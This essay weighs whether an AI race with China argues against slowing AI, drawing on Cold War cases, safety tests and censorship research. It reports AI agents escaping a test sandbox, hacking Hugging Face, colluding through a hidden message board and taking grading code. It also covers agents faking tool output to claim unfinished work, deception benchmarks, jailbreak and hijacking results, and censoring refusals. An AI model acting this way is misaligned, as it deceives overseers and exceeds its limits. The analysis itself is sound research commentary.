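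Soviet secrecy and boasting explain part of the error. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, announced in 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and some American analysts believed him. But the estimates also followed the interests of the people making them. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, predicted about 200 missiles for mid-1961, while the Army and Navy predicted about 50 (Bird and Bird, *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). Analysts had also decided that missile sites might exist even without evidence of them, as Groves had reasoned about the German bomb. That rule is sensible when missing a threat would be disastrous, but it makes the absence of a threat very hard to discover.

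Satellite photographs settled the matter. The first successful flight of the Corona programme, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Over the following year, analysts checked suspected missile sites and found that most held no missiles. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, separately told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing.

*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a September estimate published by the State Department, judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better design. It predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. A later estimate, also published by the State Department, put the number in service in October 1963 at 105 to 120. The Soviet build-up did come, but it was much smaller than the Americans had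 earlier expected and came about two years later.

In the meantime the United States had started or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack. Bird and Bird conclude that it was ahead in missiles by 1961 and probably as early as 1959. Belfield thinks the scare brought the mass deployment of ICBMs forward by around five years. He also suspects that it worsened the crises over Berlin and Cuba, partly because Washington revealed the true missile balance in a speech that humiliated Khrushchev. This second claim is more speculative, since both crises had other causes. Once again, better information undermined the case for a programme without slowing it, and the United States kept building missiles after 1961.

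### Biological weapons

The history of biological weapons supports the claim better. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty to ban the weapons worldwide. American and Soviet negotiators removed the provision for inspections from the British draft, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972.

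A few months earlier, at the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes 40 to 50 research and production facilities, some run by an organisation that posed as civilian. At least seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year if war seemed near. All of this was illegal from 1975, when the treaty came into force. The Federation of American Scientists, in *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls the programme by far the largest of its kind in history.

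The director of one of the main laboratories defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the work to British and American officials. Their governments then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to close the programme as many as fifteen times in little over a year. He denied that it existed, but Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, about twenty years after the decision to expand it.

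Moscow's reasons are less clear. Belfield presents this as another mistaken race, in which Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat too. American deception may have encouraged that assumption. For more than a year after Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. But Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concludes that the deception did not affect the decision, and Soviet intelligence never found a site where such work might be happening. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, points to another motive. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and scientists who wanted to work on genetic engineering won support by promising weapons. The official records are still secret, so none of these explanations is certain.

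Whatever the motive, the United States stopped and the Soviet Union used the opportunity to go further ahead. This is about as close a precedent as an opponent of slowing AI could find. But continuing the American programme probably would not have prevented the Soviet advance. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, before any other country had one, and it had run alongside the American programme for decades.

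The United States also lost less by giving up these weapons than the scale of the Soviet programme suggests. Soviet scientists had tested new agents by 1990, but the stockpiles still held older strains without genetic modification, and the aircraft meant to deliver them could not reach any American state except Alaska. Europe and China were in much greater danger. The United States could risk giving up these weapons because it still had nuclear ones to deter an attack. If superintelligence gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a country that had given it up would have no comparable deterrent.

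### How much the cases can prove

The biological weapons case is the only direct test of the claim, because it is the only one in which the United States stopped. The German decision comes close, since German leaders did not believe in an American bomb and so were not responding to one. If the Americans had waited in 1942, Germany would almost certainly still have had no bomb by the end of the war. The Soviet Union, however, eventually built everything the Americans feared it would. A short American delay would have been much safer than people thought at the time, but the safety of a delay lasting decades would have depended on Soviet restraint.

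A handful of cases cannot show how often such fears are right. Another reader pointed out that Belfield's essay focused on two mistaken races and mentioned the counterexamples, such as the underestimate of the Soviet bomb, only in passing. Belfield agreed. He said he had meant the essay as a warning to check whether a race is really happening, and that he would like somebody to count the cases properly.

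### How AI differs

Chinese AI is much easier to assess than the German bomb or Soviet missiles were, because anyone can use a Chinese model soon after its release. The fear that a rival will keep going is also better founded for AI than it was for the German bomb. The German project faded because the government put its resources into other things, whereas Chinese AI companies have paying customers to sustain them.

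It is harder to tell what Beijing intends. In February 1961 the CIA's Sherman Kent drafted a briefing that explained the weakness of the missile estimates. He wrote that analysts stood on "reasonably firm ground" on the testing and performance of Soviet missiles, because they could monitor the test flights, but on "very different ground" on how many missiles the Soviet Union was producing and deploying. Public AI models similarly give a good idea of what Chinese developers can do, but little idea of whether the government plans to pool the country's compute and try for superintelligence.

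Belfield suggests watching for leading researchers who stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location of compute. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing. The biological programme shows how much a determined state can hide, but its laboratories could pass for civilian ones, whereas a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to disguise.

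AI also spreads faster than nuclear technology did. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, Britain seven years after and China nineteen. Chinese AI developers follow within months, partly by learning from American models, so an American sprint gains a shorter lead and also speeds up Chinese developers. Ord estimates that even under wartime security, key ideas about the bomb leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He concludes that AI developers cannot build powerful systems first and leave safety until just before the end, because rivals would be close behind by then. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans to use a lead to work on safety face the same difficulty unless developers can prevent the copying.

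How much a short lead matters depends on how suddenly AI improves. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nuclear weapons were unusual because a country either had them or did not. In his view, nobody gained lasting power by being first with electricity or cars, and a country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI. He makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a six-month lead becomes an enormous technological advantage overnight. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner take a slower version of this seriously, so the comparison with electricity is unlikely to persuade them. But Alexander points out that in a fast takeoff, developers would have no time to find and correct faults between versions. Unless they had already solved technical alignment, the first country to get there would probably lose control of its AI.

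## Would Chinese developers do less to keep AI under human control?

Chinese developers publish less about safety than American ones, and most of their models are easier to misuse. There is much less evidence that their models are harder to control. Tests of deception give no consistent ranking by country, and the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their restrictions happened at OpenAI, an American company.

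### Safety tests and refusals

According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. None had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These figures measure disclosure, which is a reasonable sign of care because outsiders cannot check unpublished tests. It is a rough sign, though, since a laboratory can test its models without publishing the results, or publish alarming results and release the model anyway.

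The most quoted comparison of actual models is from September 2025, when CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. Part of the test used a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American models with 8%, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that the requests included phishing and malware, and that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from their weights instead of through the company's service. The results therefore don't reflect any filters on that service.

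The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, presented the results as a victory. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But an earlier private test had similar results. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, and it blocked none of them, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%.

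Anthropic says the pattern has continued. It cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to such weapons far more often than leading American models.

More recent results are mixed. In July 2026, CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu. The testers wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with hacking and gave each to the model directly, then again with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most requests with or without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

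GLM-5.2 was much more willing to help when nobody mentioned a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser, and it never refused. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models, but still much more often than American ones.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. In 2025, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. None of the 31 public attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer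 than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

Part of the remaining gap may come from filters that run alongside the models. CAISI tested the American models with the filters used in their public versions, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that results might differ on Z.ai's service. The comparison is still fair for misuse, because a criminal could also download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters.

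The improvement does not extend to every Chinese company. Two weeks later, British and American government testers at UK AISI and CAISI found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. Moonshot then released the weights. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presents that release as part of China's foundation for governing AI. It describes open models as a way to share the technology's benefits, but foreign evaluators note that anyone can remove the safeguards.

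### Misuse is not loss of control

These refusal tests measure whether a model will help a person do harm, which is a different problem from loss of control. A model that explains nerve agents to anyone who asks is dangerous but may be entirely obedient, and a model that refuses every such request might still hide its mistakes from its developers.

Refusing harmful requests and staying under human control are connected, however. If rewording a request is enough to get past a model's training to refuse, its developers should doubt their control over its behaviour in other unfamiliar situations. A company that skips cheap tests for misuse is also unlikely to pay for harder tests of whether its model resists correction. So the refusal results are some evidence that Chinese developers take less care, but weak evidence about which country would lose control of its AI first.

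Agent hijacking comes closer, because a hijacked agent has stopped working for its owner, but it is still obeying a person, one with an ordinary criminal purpose. A direct test would check whether a model, without being told to, lies to its operators, hides what it has done or resists being switched off. CAISI did not measure any of these in its report on GLM-5.2, but academic researchers have compared American and Chinese models on lying.

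### Which models deceive more?

In one comparison of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5%. The only American models included, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, both had rates more than three times as high.

*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) points the other way. It used a monitor to flag deceptive answers from models that nobody had told to deceive. The monitor flagged DeepSeek-R1 several times as often as a model labelled "OSS", which is apparently one of the same OpenAI models.

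Two newer tests used more recent models. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) gave seven models software development tasks and scored active and passive deception separately. *Four Bridges* (2026) put models in a multi-agent game where an informed player could be honest with the others or mislead them, and ran the game 49 times for each model.

| Test | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight comparison | gpt-oss-120B 46.77%, gpt-oss-20B 58.65% | GLM-5 14.5% |
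| *Confidently Deceptive* | "OSS" 8–15% | DeepSeek-R1 52–64% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, active | GPT-5.5 2.5%, Gemini-3.5-Flash 91% | between these two |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive | Claude Opus 4.8 0%, GPT-5.5 44% | Kimi-K2.6 99% |
| *Four Bridges* | GPT-5.6 Sol 90%, Luna 49%, Terra 6% | GLM-5.2 78% |

The developer's nationality explains little of this variation in deception rates. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, all from one company, one deceived in 6% of its games and another in 90%. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 was small enough to be chance. A model's rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5.5 was the most honest model on one half of SWE-DeceptionBench but deceived in nearly half the tasks on the other.

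*AgentDecept* (2026) studied agents that use tools, and mainly found them claiming to have finished things they had not. In one task, GLM 5.3 FlashX had to return goods to Amazon. The tools reported errors and no return went through, but the model wrote fake tool output, including return numbers. Most of the deceptive cases from both GLM 5.3 FlashX and GPT-5.6 Sol were falsifications. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of deception, while GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash deceived in only a few cases.

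Anthropic's models did best in the tests where their results are clearest. Claude Opus 5 had no confirmed deception in AgentDecept, and Claude Opus 4.8 had none on the passive half of SWE-DeceptionBench. This is some evidence that the most careful developer is American. But that claim is too weak to support the argument against waiting, because American companies also made some of the most deceptive models, and nobody can choose in advance which American company would lead.

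It is also unclear how much these tests reveal about a future superintelligence. An agent that invents a return number is covering up a failure, probably because its training rewarded it for appearing to finish, and it shows no sign of having a plan of its own. This behavior is still worrying because developers will rely on AI to report honestly on its own work, including safety work.

### Does censorship teach models to lie?

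Chinese rules require models to follow the Party's line on sensitive subjects. To satisfy the censors, a model has to withhold what it knows or give a false account, and developers reward it for doing so. Some people suspect that a model with enough practice might later use the same skill to hide its aims from its developers.

This idea fits an audit of DeepSeek, which found that politically sensitive material often appeared in the model's internal reasoning, but that the model left it out of the final answer or reworded it. If a model can learn to say something other than what it thinks about politically sensitive topics, it might also learn to do so about its own conduct.

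But American models also learn to withhold information. A model that refuses to explain how to make methamphetamine usually knows how, but has been trained not to say. Refusing openly is not lying, and the concern is stronger when a model states something false as fact. Training against that would be a problem in any country.

LieCraft, a game in which several models play together with hidden roles, showed no sign that censorship had made Chinese models better at lying than their general ability would predict. Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, the top Chinese model. But these models are now old, and the American ones' stronger general ability could have masked a small effect of censorship.

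Models from different companies differ in size, data and training as well as in politics, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of censorship. A better experiment would take two copies of one model, train only one to censor, and compare how often each lies about something unrelated, such as whether its code passed a test. The hypothesis is plausible, but until someone runs this experiment, it will have little evidence behind it.

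### Would the Party stop a rogue AI sooner?

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies the Chinese leadership, gives a reason to expect tighter human control of AI in China. He argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the Party is so preoccupied with holding power that it would be wary of AI that nobody commands. It would see what Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" as an invading force. It would place officials in government agencies and companies to watch for AI that resisted correction, and it could shut down a project even if its owners objected.

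Chinese leaders seem to see AI as a possible threat to their rule. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's main intelligence agency, warned that AI could endanger political stability and the Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (2026). Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve Party control. Beijing has also put other aims ahead of its AI industry. It turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, and it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI, which makes the technology less profitable for employers.

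But a rogue AI, meaning one that pursues goals its operators did not give it, is only one way AI could threaten the Party. Citizens could also use an uncensored chatbot to organise a protest. The government could respond by making companies filter their models more strictly, but that would not stop a model from deceiving its developers. Shih's argument works only if officials recognise the danger of rogue AI and learn of it in time.

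Authoritarian governments have often learned of dangers too late. Soviet reactor specialists had known since 1983 that lowering the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly raise its power, but nobody had properly warned the operators who pressed the shutdown button in April 1986. An official posted to a Chinese AI laboratory might similarly keep quiet about a fault, because reporting it would delay a national priority and could make him look like a troublemaker.

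At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, local Chinese officials suppressed warnings for weeks before leaders in Beijing decided to act. On 3 January 2020, police in Wuhan made the doctor Li Wenliang sign a reprimand for warning colleagues about a new disease. On 23 January, the government sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million people, acting more forcefully than almost any democracy would have. A three-week delay could matter even more with AI that was improving itself quickly.

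An engineer in China who saw something alarming would have to tell superiors privately and hope they passed it on. People are cautious in public even when they translate essays. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a nearly complete Chinese translation of Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" that left out the paragraph naming the CCP as a threat. Such cuts are probably self-censorship, and lab staff might censor themselves in the same way about a failure that embarrassed the state.

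American researchers can speak much more freely. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic. He had previously worked at OpenAI and said neither company was "acting responsibly" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

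But a public warning does not guarantee a response. On 26 September, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He compared fears about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as global warming, and gave the American lead over China as a reason to carry on. So the American system is better at exposing a problem, and the Chinese system might be better at stopping one that its leaders already believe in, but neither advantage is enough alone.

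### Chinese rules and warnings

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for purposes other than keeping it under human control. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to assess the chatbots' security and register their algorithms with the government. The accompanying technical standard deals mainly with what chatbots say, including political content, discrimination and violations of personal rights. The rules exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public. This exemption leaves a serious gap in protection against loss of control, because a capable model could escape while its developers were still testing it.

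In September 2025 Chinese standards bodies published a second version of their AI safety framework, which lists loss of control among the risks but is guidance rather than law. Regulators also enforce binding rules unevenly. They tend to work in campaigns, cracking down on whatever the Party is most worried about at the time.

Companies have also made promises. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed domestic commitments to test their models and set up safety teams. The small number of evaluations published in 2025 suggests that many had made little progress, at least on work visible to outsiders.

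Chinese experts who fear losing control of AI can easily voice that fear in public. One of the best known is Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance. According to the news site Guancha, he told the World Peace Forum in July 2026 that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction, and that people must not forget their duty to control it. In January, the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, had published a discussion with him about superintelligence (Peng and Zeng (2026), in *为何全球关注超级人工智能*, "Why the world is watching superintelligence").

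The Party's own journals have moved in his direction, though not all at once. In June, Red Flag Manuscripts published Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?"), which described AI as a tool without a will of its own. Yang thought panic about machines replacing people came from misunderstanding the technology and could lead to strategic mistakes.

On 16 November, Qiushi, the Party's leading theoretical journal, took a much more alarming view, warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expected and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

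The article makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders are unaware of the danger, since an official journal would not print such a warning if those leaders thought the idea absurd. But it did not call for slowing down, and some readers took it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are working towards the kind of AI that could cause such an explosion. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may be preparing for faulty products while underestimating the chance of building an AI they cannot switch off.

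### The American record

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could attack computer systems. It had relaxed their safeguards to find the limits of their ability, but had not given them direct internet access. The models used a security flaw they found to break out of their isolated environment. They guessed that Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, might hold material about the test, so they broke into its servers and searched them. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who takes the blame if AI escapes control?"), compares them to students who leave an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers.

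METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate and that the attack was foreseeable.

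The agents broke a limit their developers had set, coordinated without permission and interfered with the system evaluating them. This is much better evidence about control than any jailbreak test. People could still stop the agents, so it was not a full loss of control.

Other American models have behaved badly in tests. Britain's AISI disclosed that in its July cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people on the live internet without permission. According to Forkast, the agents created false identities and tried to persuade software developers to approve malicious code. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no real harm resulted.

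In an article on Qiushi's website, Zhong blames the Hugging Face attack on American policy, which Zhong says leaves AI to the market and pays too little attention to safety. The criticism serves Beijing, and it does not show that a Chinese company would have done better. No comparable attack by Chinese agents is publicly known, but Chinese models are weaker at hacking, and their developers may run fewer tests of this kind or may have kept an incident quiet. OpenAI disclosed its failure within days, and the American record looks worse partly because more of it is public.

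American companies have also weakened their safety promises. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train an AI system unless it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. It still publishes more about safety than its Chinese competitors, but it no longer has a rule that would require it to stop training. This matters because Anthropic cites poor Chinese safety practices as a reason for American leadership, and it is one of the companies that would lead.

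More care would help only to a point, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm") reports that in September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. Part of the difficulty is that models now reason while using outside tools, talking to different people and working with thousands of other agents, so developers can no longer count on a private record of a model's thinking that nothing else has influenced. A Chinese company at the frontier would face the same difficulty, probably with less published testing to reveal when it was failing.

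## What political values are built into Chinese and American models?

Chinese law requires public chatbots to follow the Communist Party's line, and experiments show that Chinese models often do so on subjects the Party considers sensitive. They answer broader questions of morality and government much as American models do. Researchers have hardly tested whether a Chinese model would help a ruler hold on to power.

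### How Chinese law reaches the model

China makes AI companies responsible for censoring their own products, as it has long done with social media companies. Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, requires AI companies to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Categories this broad could cover almost any criticism of the government.

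Under the rules, services must register before launch if they could shape public opinion or help people mobilise. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The practical details are in a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect that month. DeepSeek, Alibaba and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of socialist values.

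Companies must first sample each source of training data, reject it if more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter whatever they keep. They then write at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and add new ones every month. They can use these questions to improve the model, fine-tune it on examples that human reviewers have approved, and test it again. To pass, the model must give answers free of the listed risks in at least 90% of a sample. The standard counts the model's unprocessed answers, so a company cannot pass just by filtering the output.

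A separate test covers refusals. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and answer at least 95% of a sample of permitted ones, which cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model that avoided politics altogether would fail, so companies have a reason to teach their models the official view as well as when to refuse.

After launch, companies monitor what users type and can suspend people who keep entering forbidden content. They also maintain a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords, which they update weekly.

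It is unclear how closely companies follow the standards. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from a research centre at Georgetown University, questions whether companies rushing to release new models will heed them. But the CAC enforces the underlying rules. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by Pan and Xu, reports that the CAC ran a campaign from April to July 2025 that made companies change their models. The developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources, and others got better at blocking political content.

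### What Chinese models will not discuss

Pan and Xu also measured the censorship by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, generally asking each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the questions, while no American model refused more than 3%. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology cannot explain most of the difference in refusals.

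Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one whose tested version came out before the 2023 rules took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the censorship, but one model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its low refusal rate.

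For a later paper, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. Given the Chinese version of the request, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

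The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests that only criticised the government. They refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government, and 42% of requests that opposed it without organising anyone. Earlier research found the same priority among China's internet censors, who often left criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together. General caution would not produce this pattern, so the models seem to have picked up a specific concern of the Chinese state.

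The American models in the experiment showed a weaker version of the same pattern. They refused 23% of the requests about China and none of the foreign ones. One possible reason is user safety. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) quotes a refusal from Claude Opus 4 on the grounds that making protest materials critical of governments could put people at risk. This is a very different reason from protecting the Party, but a refusal for either reason leaves someone in Shanghai without help writing a petition.

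In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures. They likewise found some censorship in all three groups, and it mostly suited the developer's home audience.

Counting refusals misses some of the censorship. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand, using 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. Asked in Chinese to comment on each topic, the model returned an error or a blank for only 12 (1.9%). For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 harmless topics.

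The keyword count is a crude measure because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat the keywords and still mislead. Qiu and colleagues therefore also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model and compared that model's answers with R1's. R1's answers tended to leave out references to transparency, government accountability and civic mobilisation.

Newer models may refuse less and slant their answers more. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found this shift in Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3.5-9B replied to all 16 sensitive prompts about China. Two replies were short censorship scripts, and the other 14 had the highest possible score for political slant. The refusal test in China's standard rewards this behaviour, but the experiment cannot show that the standard caused it. Readers can recognise a refusal more easily than a slanted answer.

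Censorship can look like safety, because a model that avoids all political subjects will also decline to write propaganda. To separate the two, *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China. Ten of the models treated the claims much like any other political topic. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of them, compared with 70% of harmless political claims. For two Chinese developers' models, however, part of what had looked like resistance to misuse was political censorship.

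### Do Chinese models prefer authoritarian government?

A model can avoid discussing Tiananmen Square without supporting one-party rule, if models can hold political views at all. Researchers have tested models for broader attitudes by giving them the questionnaires that social scientists give to people.

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two moral surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models. One measures agreement with 36 moral statements, including some on loyalty and authority. The other covers whether 19 actions, such as divorce, are ever justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey of actions, the Chinese models leaned toward American answers only slightly less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

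So the legal duty to uphold socialist values has not given these models a distinctively Chinese morality. The most likely reason is that developers in both countries train on much of the same text. But the surveys left out questions about political regimes, which matter most here.

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025) first gave eight models an old psychological test of authoritarian attitudes, with statements such as "An insult to our honor should always be punished." Most models leaned against authoritarianism, though less so in Mandarin than in English. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an American model, had the most authoritarian score in either language when tested in Mandarin.

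They then asked the models 39 questions about the leader of each of 197 countries, and turned the answers into an approval score from −1 to 1. The table shows how much higher each model scored democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. It leaves out a French model, and also Claude and Grok, which refused many of the questions.

| Model | Country | Gap in English | Gap in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
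| GPT-4o | US | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | US | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |

In English, the two Chinese models favoured democratic leaders slightly more than the American ones did. In Mandarin, DeepSeek's preference almost disappeared, but Llama's also fell by half, and Qwen's was still larger than GPT-4o's. These models are more than a year old, and answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of how a model would act. Still, the results should surprise anyone who expects Chinese developers to produce models that openly admire dictatorship.

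### Does the language matter more than the developer?

The opinions a model expresses depend heavily on the language it is using. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared 7,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and an OpenAI model. R1's anti-American slant was most common in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland. It was half as common in Traditional Chinese, which people use in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and almost absent in English.

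American models' answers also change with the language of the question. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were more favourable to Beijing when questioned in Chinese. Waight (2026) traces such effects to training data. Models learn Chinese partly from China's state-coordinated media, so Beijing can influence models it does not regulate, perhaps without meaning to. An American lead would therefore not be enough to keep the Party's views out of AI.

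How often a model refuses depends more on its developer than on the language of the request. Pan and Xu found that all the models they could compare refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. Language still affects how a model withholds help. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from about 62 percentage points to 20, partly because the models often dodged requests in Chinese instead of refusing outright. These evasions made up 23% of the answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

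A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that much of the censorship comes from later training, after a model has learned from its main body of text. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it used only prompts that R1 had censored. Even so, V3 should have censored far more of them if the censorship came mainly from the text the models learned from.

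### How easily can people remove it?

If censorship comes from later training, more training should be able to undo it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two methods that independent groups have used on R1, an open-weight model. Some trained it further on factual answers to the questions it had avoided. Others found the parameters most closely linked to censorship and removed them. Both methods reduced refusals and left the model's general ability largely intact.

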